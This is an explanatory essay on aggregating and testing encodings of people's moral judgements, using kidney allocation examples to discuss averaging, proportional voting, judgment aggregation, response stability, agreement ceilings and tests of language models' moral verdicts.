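Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what this kind of averaging does to a minority. They imagined two groups whose members all agree with one another. Each person's weights form an arrow of the same length, and its direction shows how much each feature matters relative to the others. The average arrow points somewhere between the two groups' arrows, closer to the majority's. The minority's share of disputed cases is

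share won = (angle between majority and average) / (angle between majority and minority)

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of all cases that the groups dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One in six | 30% |
| One in two | 26% |
| Five in six | 13% |

Averaging therefore protects a minority least when the minority disagrees most with everyone else. It still protects this minority more than following the majority in each case or taking the median of each weight, since neither of those would protect it at all.

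The results are worse for the minority if people answer strategically. Suppose 70% of people care only about urgency and the other 30% only about waiting time. Honest answers give urgency a weight of 0.7 and waiting 0.3. But members of the majority could pretend that a long wait should count against a patient, and report 0.90 for urgency and −0.43 for waiting. The average is then 0.63 for urgency and zero for waiting, so only urgency counts, as the majority wanted. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever neither group can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute.

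This manipulation requires people to know roughly what the other group thinks and how large it is. The analysis also assumes that people state their weights directly. Strangers answering forty questions online are unlikely to manage such manipulation, but organised groups in a public consultation might.

### Giving every view some of the decisions

If each decision followed the view of one person drawn at random, a 30% minority would win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody could gain by lying about their view. Economists have known about this method for decades and mostly disliked it, because it leaves important decisions to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

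The earlier tie-breaking algorithm for kidney exchange used a single set of scores, so it always preferred the most popular type of patient. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) used the same survey answers to estimate a bell-shaped distribution of weights for age, drinking and past cancer. Whenever a patient and donor join the exchange, the software draws a set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The software still maximises the number of transplants first.

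Freedman ran 50 simulations of five years each and recorded how highly the drawn weights ranked each recipient among the eight types of patient, with 1 the best. The median average rank was 3.24 with drawn weights, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 when the software ignored people's preferences. All three methods matched about 62% of patients. The comparison favours the method with drawn weights, because Freedman judged each transplant by the same weights that this method used to choose it.

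Looking at who received kidneys is more informative. Under the single set of scores, the most popular type of patient nearly always got a match. Drawing weights still favoured the popular types, but by less. It therefore helped both respondents with unusual views and patients whom most respondents ranked low. These two minorities will not always benefit together, because an unusual view may be harsher on unpopular patients than the average view. A random draw will also sometimes follow a cruel opinion that few people hold, which a vote would filter out. A single bell curve also represents two opposed camps badly, since it may produce many moderate views that nobody holds.

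Software can also give a group its share of decisions without using chance, by keeping track of who has won before. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, note that under ordinary voting a fixed bloc of 51% of voters can win every decision. They study rules under which a group of α% of voters who always agree is guaranteed to get its way on at least about α% of decisions.

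One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, gives each decision a load of 1, which is shared among the voters who support the chosen option. It chooses the option that keeps the largest total load on any voter as low as possible. Suppose seven people always disagree with three others. The seven win the first two decisions, which brings each of their loads to 2/7. A third win would raise this to 3/7, but a win for the three would give each of them a load of only 1/3, so the three win the third decision. After ten decisions, the seven have won seven times and the three have won three times.

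Chandak and colleagues tested such rules on Moral Machine data, using one model for each of 197 countries. The test used options on which the countries disagreed strongly. The rules spread satisfaction much more evenly among countries than ordinary voting did. They also trained a single model on equal numbers of answers from every country, and it made the same choice as ordinary voting in 84% of rounds. Pooling everyone's answers can therefore work much like majority rule, even when each group supplies the same amount of data.

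Sharing out decisions is fair to the people consulted, but it may not look fair to patients. Two pairs of patients with identical files could get opposite verdicts because the software drew different weights or because it was the minority's turn to decide. This matters less at a food charity, which considers the same organisations repeatedly, so they can expect their luck to even out, whereas a kidney patient may not get another chance. Still, if the solver would otherwise break a tie arbitrarily, a draw that reflects people's views is probably no worse for the patient who loses.

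### Majority reasons and majority verdicts

People can also disagree in a way that makes their reasons and their verdicts point in opposite directions. Suppose a charity owes someone a hardship grant if their need is real and not self-inflicted. Three assessors consider the same applicant:

| | Is the need real? | Is it not self-inflicted? | Is the grant due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
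| Assessor 2 | yes | no | no |
| Assessor 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority accepts each condition, yet a majority rejects the grant, although every assessor has reasoned correctly. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase, even though two of them accept each condition.

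List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule cannot solve the problem if the rule must accept any consistent set of answers from each person, count everyone equally, and decide every question in the same way, using only people's answers to that question. When the questions include two conditions and their combination, no such rule can guarantee that the group's answers are complete and consistent.

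The example of the three assessors shows why. Under these requirements, only the number of people who hold an opinion can determine whether the group adopts it. If two out of three is enough, the group accepts both conditions but also accepts that no grant is due, which is inconsistent. If two is not enough, the group must side with the single assessor on every question, so it awards the grant while rejecting both conditions for it.

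A group therefore has to give something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes two options. In a premise-based procedure, people vote on the conditions and the verdict follows logically, so the applicant gets the grant. In a conclusion-based procedure, people vote only on the verdict, so she does not get the grant.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting still gives consistent answers if people can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose answers are consistent. This could happen if assessors differed only in how strict they were. No ordering of the three assessors in the table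 meets this condition.

Polling people about each condition and writing the results into a rule is a premise-based procedure, while fitting a model to majority verdicts is a conclusion-based one. Two teams using these procedures could consult the same people, make no mistakes, and still build systems that treat this applicant differently. Averaging the weights for waiting time and counting votes between patients A and B produced the same kind of conflict. This conflict, unlike the gap in the experiments with dress codes and dogs, remains even if everyone answers the same way both times.

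A good argument for voting on verdicts is that majority voting is the only way to choose between two options that meets a short list of requirements, such as giving every vote equal weight. Kenneth May proved this in 1952, as List and Pettit explain in a companion paper. But if the charity refuses the grant this way, it cannot give the applicant a reason that most assessors accept, because most of them think her need is real and most think it is not self-inflicted. A charity that publishes its conditions should probably vote on those, since applicants can then challenge each finding. The drawback is that the charity would award this grant even though two of the three assessors would have refused it. Assessor 2 could also block the grant by falsely denying that the need is real.

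### Who should be asked

All of these procedures start from a list of people whose views count, and changing the list can change the result as much as changing the procedure. Freedman acknowledges that online survey workers do not represent society. The committee that sets priorities for the US kidney exchange leaves out most of the people affected. The food charity project consulted widely, but it heard from the people who eat the donated food only through staff of the organisations that serve them.

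*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that giving everyone an equal say may be unjust when people are offering considered moral judgements rather than stating what they would like. For example, someone who has spent years on dialysis may understand the harm of waiting for a transplant far better than a healthy respondent does. But giving experienced people more weight requires someone to decide which experience counts, and doctors and patients may well disagree about that.

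A heavy drinker who loses a tie-break could object that 289 strangers have no authority over her treatment. She never agreed to accept their judgement, and the popularity of a view about drinkers does not make it a good reason to pass her over. Surveying more people would not answer this objection.

The best reply is that a hospital can defend a vote purely as a procedure for making decisions, without claiming that the majority is right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes such a procedure from the standard that makes a decision right. The hospital has to break the tie somehow, and it would also have to defend a committee's preference or an accident of the software to her. A vote is easier to defend if it is used only where medicine and the law leave a choice, excludes features that nobody should use however popular they are, and includes people who could end up in her position.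 She should also be able to challenge how the hospital applied the result.

This reply is convincing for ties between patients with equally strong medical claims. It is much weaker if public opinion starts to outweigh medical benefit, and it does not justify a survey that did not include patients.

People may also change their views after hearing from those who would lose. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining interviews about moral decisions with citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss an issue before making recommendations. Discussion could show that someone's objection to drinkers is based on a medical mistake, which no voting formula would reveal. But discussion takes far more time than a survey, and confident speakers may sway the rest. Keswani and colleagues also warn that a combined model cannot represent a group if the models of its individual members are inaccurate.

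## Testing whether the encoding agrees with the people it represents

Verdict agreement measures the accuracy of a model of one person's judgement by how often it gives the verdict that person would give. Designers can use it for a written rule, a set of weights or a prompted language model. The result is hard to interpret because people are not always consistent. If someone choosing between the same two patients gives the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Thursday, a model that always gives the same verdict can match only one of those answers.

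### The test step by step

A designer can run the test like this:

1. Before fitting or adjusting anything, set some cases aside.
2. After finishing the encoding, ask the people it represents for verdicts on those cases, preferably on a later day.
3. Show each person some of the cases more than once, in different sessions, with the patients swapped from left to right and their features in a new order.
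4. Calculate how often the encoding's verdicts match the fresh ones. Compare this figure with the score of a very simple method and with how often people repeat their own verdicts.
5. Make the same comparison for the hard cases alone.

Setting cases aside for testing prevents an encoding from getting credit for matching verdicts used to build it, which was a weakness in the test of GenEth's principles. Waiting a day or more between sittings helps because answers from a single sitting may all reflect the same mood. A simple method for comparison might always pick the patient with more years of life to gain. If that method matches 85% of verdicts, an elaborate model that matches 88% is only a small improvement. A test with 50 verdicts can't distinguish the two, because an agreement of 85% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

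An overall agreement score can hide serious faults when most test cases are easy. Suppose that 80% of the cases are easy. One encoding matches 98% of people's verdicts on easy cases and 60% on hard ones, and another matches 92% and 84%. Both score 90.4% overall. The first does little better than chance on the hard cases, where the hospital most needs help, while the second makes mistakes on easy cases that hardly any person would make. The designer should identify hard cases by how much people disagree about them. Choosing cases that the encoding scores as nearly tied would leave out any case where it strongly favours the wrong option.

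### How often people repeat their own verdicts

Response stability is how often a person gives the same verdict when the same case comes back. Boerstler and colleagues designed their two kidney experiments to measure it. They recruited 30 people for the first experiment and analysed the 19 who answered enough questions. For the second, they recruited 82 and analysed 52. Participants completed up to ten sessions, seeing each of six repeated pairs once per session in the first experiment and twice per session in the second. The researchers shuffled the layout to make participants less likely to recognise the repeated pairs.

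A participant's stability on a repeated pair was the share of their answers that favoured the patient they chose more often. Someone who picked A in 16 of 20 answers was 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, and the measure slightly overstates the stability of people who waver. A participant who tossed a coin for all 20 answers would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

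The table gives the results of the second experiment. In the first divisive pair, patient A had 25 years of life to gain and patient B had waited longer.

| Pair | Share of all choices won by the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First divisive pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second divisive pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third divisive pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

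Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs. In the first experiment, stability was also about 99% on easy pairs, and it ranged from 89.7% to 95.3% on the three pairs the researchers expected to be divisive. But two of those three were not divisive, since about 92% of choices went to the same patient.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. On all three divisive pairs in the second experiment, participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. On the second pair, for example, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer. The software also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so misclicks cannot explain much either.

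Difficulty is a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant and found that, among divisive pairs, people wavered more when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). This result is partly circular because the researchers fitted the weights to all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Someone who wavered on a pair would therefore tend to get weights that gave the two patients similar scores.

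The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second experiment, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. Some disagreement is unavoidable because 60 answers are too few to determine anyone's views exactly. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated a decision-maker who followed a fixed list of rules perfectly, and found that models of that decision-maker agreed 88.6% of the time. The nine-point difference suggests that real participants weighed the features differently from one session to the next, although a person's approach may also be harder to learn than a short list of rules.

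Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only six points less than two models of the same person. The comparison understates this gap because the researchers built each model from all of a person's sessions when comparing different people, but from only one session when comparing people with themselves.

### The highest agreement an encoding can reach

Suppose someone picks patient A 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. The best possible encoding always predicts patient A and is right 86% of the time. More data about this person's choices or a better model can't raise that figure, because there is no way to predict which answers will be the other 14%.

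The chance that two of this person's own answers match is lower. Both are A with probability 0.86 × 0.86, and both are B with probability 0.14 × 0.14. For a person who gives their usual answer with probability p, the chance of a match is

p² + (1 − p)²

which is about 0.76 when p is 0.86. An encoding can therefore agree with a person more often than the person does. If it matches 80% of this person's answers, it beats the 76% and still falls short of the 86% it could reach.

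Researchers often compare how well a model predicts people's answers with how consistently those people answer the same questions twice. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had a language model answer questions about politics, religion and family as if it were each of 1,052 US adults, using a two-hour interview and a survey from each person. The simulations matched 72.8% of people's answers. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answers 79.5% of the time.

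Always giving the most common answer would have matched 59.3%. The simulations scored 13.5 points above that baseline, which is about two thirds of the 20.2-point gap between the baseline and people's own repeat rate. Dividing the simulations' score by the repeat rate gives 92%, but that ignores the baseline. The repeat rate is not a ceiling, for the reason given above, so the best possible score may be higher.

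These calculations are less accurate when they use averages over people who differ in stability. Suppose one person always picks A and another picks A 72% of the time. Their average stability is 86%, for which the formula gives a repeat rate of 76%. But the first person's answers always match and the second's match about 60% of the time, so the average repeat rate is 80%. A designer who knew only the 80% and worked backwards with the formula would put the ceiling at 89%, three points too high. The first divisive pair probably had a similar problem, since 20 participants always gave the same answer but 15 were less than 80% stable. Allowing for that spread raises the expected repeat rate from 76% to about 80%.

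An average can also hide whose judgements the encoding predicts less well than it could. If it is right 72% of the time for each of the two people in the example, it has done as well as possible for the second person but got 28% of the first person's cases wrong, even though all of them were predictable. Designers should therefore calculate the ceiling separately for each person and each repeated case before averaging.

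The highest possible agreement is much lower when a single encoding has to serve everyone. In the second divisive pair, a program with one fixed verdict can match at most 52.9% of all choices, even though participants gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. Most of the shortfall comes from disagreement between people, so a better model of the average participant would not remove it.

Cousins and colleagues fitted models to the same experiments, the best of which predicted about 90% of each person's answers. That may be close to the best any model could do, since stability across all six repeated pairs in the second experiment averaged 93.1%. But the researchers tested the models on random pairs shown only once, so nobody knows how often participants would have given the same answers to those pairs again.

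### When models go out of date

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the experiment to test whether people's views also shift over time. They invited participants to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions, including 132 who completed all five. People willing to return that often may be more careful than most, so the results could understate how much the wider public wavers.

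Each session had 60 pairs of patients, now described by eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest of these, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest the features were split four to four.

Participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They did so more often when the two options scored almost the same under their own estimated weights. This time the researchers estimated those weights only from pairs that were not repeated, which avoids the circularity in the earlier result. Participants who took more features into account and those who took longer to answer also gave less stable answers.

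As in the earlier experiments, the researchers fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split participants at the median, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their fitted models were:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | How their judgement changed over the sessions |
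|---|---|---|---|
| stable | stable | 147 | relied more and more on their most important feature |
| stable | unstable | 49 | did the same, but started with a more complicated approach |
| unstable | stable | 55 | kept using many features in much the same way |
| unstable | unstable | 153 | kept using many features, but changed their relative importance a lot |

The table shows that people waver in different ways. Someone in the third group seems to have a settled but complicated approach that gives varying results in close cases, whereas someone in the fourth group may be changing their approach. The table does not show how many people waver too much for a model to be useful, because splitting at the median guarantees that about half of the participants count as unstable.

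Prediction was worst for the fourth group. A neural network with a Bradley-Terry structure had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the first group. A small language model (GPT-2), trained on everyone's pooled answers, was less accurate than the neural network for all four groups, but its gap between the first and fourth groups was 5 points. Part of these gaps arises because even a model that had perfectly learned a wavering person's usual verdicts would often fail to predict their actual answers.

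Predictions also got worse over time, which the ceiling does not explain. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later sessions in batches of ten questions. For the fourth group, errors became significantly more frequent with time in three of the four comparisons. Constant noise would cause as many errors the next day as a week later, so these participants had either changed their views or become less careful. The increase was only a few percentage points, but the study lasted less than two weeks, and a hospital might use the same model for years. A designer can check for drift by collecting a batch of new verdicts soon after fitting the model and another some months later.

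### Which changes of mind an encoding should follow

Suppose a participant favours patient A in the first session and patient B in the fifth. The encoding should reflect the change if she has been thinking about what two more years of waiting do to someone, but not if she was tired and looked only at the waiting times. Her answers would be the same in either case. Keswani and colleagues face this problem with participants who came to rely on fewer features. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them or grown bored, and the researchers acknowledge that the choices alone cannot show which.

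Philosophers have a method for deliberately revising moral views, which John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes how a person works back and forth between their judgements about particular cases and the principles they think govern them. When the two conflict, the person may revise either. The wide version also brings in background theories, such as an account of what fairness is for.

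For example, the participant might pick patient A even though B has waited longer and she believes that whoever has waited longest should come first. She could change her verdict to B. She could limit the principle, so that waiting time decides only when patients would benefit about equally, and then check what the new principle implies for other pairs. Or she could learn more about life on dialysis and reconsider both the verdict and the principle. She reaches equilibrium when her verdicts, principles and background beliefs support one another, though new information can always lead her to revise them.

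By this standard, an encoding should follow a change of mind if the change removes a conflict and the person can explain it. A change caused by inattention meets neither condition. Most short-term changes probably do not meet the standard, according to evidence from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022). They asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, and asked again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% moved from one side of the scale to the other.

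When 241 of the participants answered a third time, those who had switched sides once were more likely to switch again, whereas a view that changes for a reason ought to stay changed. Only about a fifth of the switches came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. This is fairly good evidence that such changes are mostly noise, although people often do not know why they changed an answer, and nobody had given these participants new facts or arguments between sessions. Members of a hospital's ethics committee would hear arguments from colleagues, so they might well have better reasons for changing their minds.

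Discarding unstable verdicts to remove the noise is a poor way to prepare data for a model. People waver most on close cases, and as Boerstler and colleagues point out, these cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line. Discarding such verdicts is sensible for someone building a moral theory. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls would have people start by dropping judgements that do not last, that they hold with little confidence, or that they made while distraught.

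A better approach is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. However, stability does not prove better judgement, since someone who has just defended an answer may repeat it out of pride.

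Some people will have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and suggests testing whether those endorsements predict what they choose when principles conflict. Others may be indifferent between two patients and pick either one on different days. An encoding should record that indifference and leave the choice to another procedure, because the outcome still matters to the patients.

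### Changing one feature or only the wording

An encoding can match people's verdicts on a set of cases and still respond to the wrong features. A designer can detect this with a paired test, which gives the system and people two cases that differ in one feature and checks whether that feature changes their verdicts. For example, the designer might change only patient B's waiting time, from seven years to nine. If many people switch to B and the encoding never does, it probably gives waiting time too little weight. Auditors can use the same method to look for unequal treatment, for instance by changing only a patient's race.

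Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran paired tests on 22 language models, using dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. In one, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. The researchers changed each dilemma by spelling out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, by describing the suffering vividly, or by replacing strangers with family. They also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma, so nobody could notice what had changed and adjust their answer to seem consistent.

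All three changes made both people and models more willing to break the rule. People responded most when family was involved (an increase of 12.2 percentage points) and least when the researchers spelled out the harm (8.3 points). Most models instead responded most to the harm.

Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably agree with them about the changes. GPT-4o Mini matched people's leaning on 65% of the originals, and OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes followed people's reactions to vivid suffering more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against GPT-4o Mini's 0.50. These correlations are rough. If the researchers divided participants evenly, only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, which makes the measured effect of a change on any one dilemma uncertain by more than 10 points. Even so, matching people on a fixed set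 of cases does not guarantee that a model will respond as they do when a fact changes.

A rewording test keeps the facts of a case and changes only how the case or question is put, so the verdict should stay the same. The result has to be compared with how often the system changes its verdict on identical text, just as a test of agreement has to take account of how consistent people's own judgements are. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum and asked four models who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. But the models also changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts when they were given the same text again, so the edits themselves may have had little effect.

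Other changes had effects well above this background level. Retelling the conflict from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3% of verdicts, and asking for an explanation before the verdict altered 22.8%. The four models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are no longer current, but a hospital that uses any language model should still check whether a patient's own letter and a doctor's summary of it lead to the same verdict.

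*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that a model may give the same verdict after a paraphrase and still be affected by whether the question is positive ("Should the hospital offer the treatment?") or negative ("Should the hospital withhold the treatment?"). *Do large language models rank moral values?* notes that the order and wording of moral questions affect human answers too, and that researchers have not settled whether models are more sensitive than people. A designer who collects verdicts with only one wording may therefore be encoding the effect of that wording.

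Training a model to be consistent does not make it agree with people. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for its own moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options then changed 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%, but the model also accepted the user's framing of a situation in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. Because a model can be consistent and still wrong, a designer needs fresh human verdicts alongside any test of consistency.

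The table lists results that should make a designer suspicious, with the causes to check first.

| Warning sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Agreement is high overall but close to chance on divisive cases | Easy cases make up most of the test |
| Agreement is clearly above the ceiling | Test cases got into the data used for fitting, or people saw the encoding's verdict before giving their own |
| Agreement is low for people whose answers are stable | The encoding lacks a feature they use, or cannot represent a threshold or interaction |
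| Agreement is low only for people who waver | They find the cases close, have no settled view, or were not paying attention |
| Agreement falls as time passes | People have changed their views, or have become less careful |
| People rely on fewer features in later sessions | They are tired, or have worked out what matters to them |
| People endorse a principle but their verdicts do not follow it | They had never considered the principle seriously, or it has exceptions they have not stated |
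| The encoding matches the original cases but not the versions with one feature changed | It relies on different features, or gives them different weights |
| New wording changes more verdicts than simply repeating the question does | The system is responding to how the case is presented |

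## Finding out what the encoding leaves out or changes

An encoding can match people's verdicts and still misrepresent how they judge. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation, they included the pair that had divided Boerstler and colleagues' participants, in which patient A has more years of life to gain and patient B has waited longer. Fourteen participants chose A. Three of them reasoned like this:

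- One looked at years of life first, ignored waiting time and working hours, and noticed that dependents and weight also favoured A.
- One counted three advantages for A and two for B, and added that dependents and years of life mattered more.
- One treated having one dependent and having two as the same, dismissed the two-year difference in waiting as small, and was left with years of life.

An encoding that picks A agrees with all three, although they might disagree with one another about the next pair. Process agreement is the extent to which an encoding reaches its verdicts using the same considerations and steps as people.

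### How people said they decided

Keswani and colleagues asked each participant to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing new rules for kidney allocation. Participants said which facts about patients should count, chose one patient from each of three pairs while explaining their reasons, and discussed the use of AI.

Ten of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or treated features in some other non-linear way. Some had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and thought waiting time mattered only once it reached that range. Others counted dependents only if they were young. Four people changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of how well a patient would live after the transplant. Six people were unsure of their judgements. The 17 who urged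 caution about AI worried about errors, bias and the loss of human empathy, and one objected that AI systems "don't think like me".

People also used the same fact for different reasons. Some counted past drinking against a patient because it suggested that the patient would not look after the new kidney. Others did so because they held the patient responsible for past behaviour. A fitted model could give drinking the same negative weight for both groups. But if a patient gave up alcohol ten years ago, the first group has little reason to object, while the second may object as much as before.

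These interviews are better evidence that people reason in different ways than of how common each way is. The sample was small, each person judged only three pairs, and people can be wrong about why they chose something. Allowing for thresholds, as Cousins and colleagues' two-stage model does, hardly improved predictions of real verdicts, so a hospital that only wants to predict ordinary cases may not need a model that reasons the way people do. It does need one to explain decisions honestly, because a patient told she lost on waiting time has been misled if the people whose judgements were encoded were thinking about dependents.

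A designer can check a stated reason by showing the person a new pair of cases that tests it. If someone says that it matters whether a patient has dependents but not how many, the designer can show them two patients who differ only in that one has one dependent and the other has four. If the person strongly prefers the patient with four, the stated reason was incomplete. If the person has no preference but the encoding strongly favours one patient, the encoding is using the number of dependents in a way the person does not.

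Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to surveys and building models that apply a person's rules first, using a weighted sum only when the rules do not settle the case. They also suggest asking participants for the number that would make two patients' claims equal, such as how long B would have to wait to have as strong a claim as A. Several answers would show whether each extra year counts the same or whether waiting suddenly matters after, say, year five.

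### Looking inside a language model

No short formula shows the steps of a language model's reasoning, and the explanation the model gives for a verdict may be false, so some researchers study its internal components. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested whether 14 open models use separate components for moral judgement.

The researchers gave the models pairs of short phrases, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", and measured whether the next word was more likely to be one like "right" or one like "wrong". Other pairs differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed.

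An earlier search had found ten attention heads in each model that seemed to matter for moral answers. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. To measure a head's effect, the researchers ran the model on the worse phrase but copied in that head's output from the better phrase, then recorded how much the answer changed. The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms, with a ratio between the two shares of 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Disabling the heads removed about a fifth to a quarter of a model's preference for the better phrase, for both moral and other norms.

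The language models in the study could tell the norms apart, so the study does not show that they distort morality by treating cruelty as a kind of bad manners. When the models completed the phrase "is a matter of", they favoured the human raters' chosen standard 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, interfering with the internal information about that standard weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11%. A model can therefore use the same pathway for two kinds of judgement and still distinguish between them.

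The study also did not compare the models with people. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether human moral judgement is separate from a general ability to evaluate conduct. If it is not, a shared pathway would make the models similar to people in this respect. The models were fairly small (1 to 14 billion parameters) and completed short phrases instead of deciding cases, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would allocate kidneys as people would.

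The study is more useful as a warning about how to test whether a model reaches moral judgements the way people do. Many internal features that had seemed to detect moral content mostly responded to the word "morally". They were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on moral ones. A company that finds a "moral feature" in its model has therefore not shown that the model's judgements depend on the same considerations as people's.

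### When people would rather not choose

A survey that makes everyone pick a patient cannot record that someone was undecided. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues showed 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also flip a coin.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
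|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |

Nearly 30% of the answers in the second group were coin flips. If undecided people simply picked at random when forced to choose, the more popular patient would win about 77% of the forced choices, but that patient won 83%. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. They seem to have had a preference but not wanted it to decide the case.

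An encoding fitted to forced choices treats even a weak preference as a reason to give one patient a kidney over another. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option. Under a model fitted to the forced answers, the other patient would be denied a kidney over one drink a week, and the decision would appear to have strong public support.

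McElfresh and colleagues also modelled several reasons for indecision. In one model, people flip a coin when the patients seem too similar. If d is the gap between the patients' scores and λ is how attractive the person finds the coin flip, then

P(coin flip) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^−d)

With λ = 1, the person flips a coin 58% of the time when the scores are equal and 12% of the time when they are 3 points apart. In other models, people are undecided because both patients seem highly deserving, because neither does, or because neither is better in every respect.

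In a second experiment, 106 people used the coin flip for at least one of 40 pairs. The similarity model fitted best for 29 of them, the model in which both patients are deserving for 22, and a neural network, which doesn't explain the indecision, for 30. Each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers, so these classifications are rough, but they count against the common assumption that an undecided person always sees the two options as about equal.

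A designer can find out how much certainty a survey has created by offering a random half of the participants an "undecided" option and comparing the two groups' answers. If many choose it, the encoding should have a third possible output. The survey also needs to ask why participants are undecided, because the reason should determine how the system handles these cases. A lottery suits someone who thinks the claims are equal, but not someone who needs more information, or who does not want to "play god" and would prefer a doctor to take responsibility.

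Training a language model on undecided answers may not be enough for it to predict when people will be undecided. The models that Dickerson and colleagues trained this way missed more than 75% of the cases in which a person had chosen to flip a coin.

### Missing facts and refusals to compare

Four of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed said they needed more information to make a firm judgement. In a survey, they would have had to guess. Someone might imagine on Monday that a patient's dependents are toddlers and on Thursday that they are teenagers, and choose differently each time. This person would look inconsistent in the data, even if they applied the same principle both times. Some apparent noise may therefore come from a fact that the survey left out.

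The person who made no distinction between one dependent and two was unsure about weighing one child's loss of a parent against two children's, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". A model with a threshold could reproduce the resulting verdicts by giving the same points for one dependent as for two. But it would also lose the person's reason, because it would score the two losses as equal when the person had declined to compare them.

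Philosophers use a small improvement to test whether someone who will not choose between two options regards them as equal. Suppose a person will not choose between two patients who differ only in that the first has one dependent and the second has two. The designer then adds one month to the first patient's life expectancy. If the person regarded the two claims as exactly equal, they should now choose the first patient. If the person still will not choose, they probably did not regard the claims as equal, and giving the patients equal scores misstates their view.

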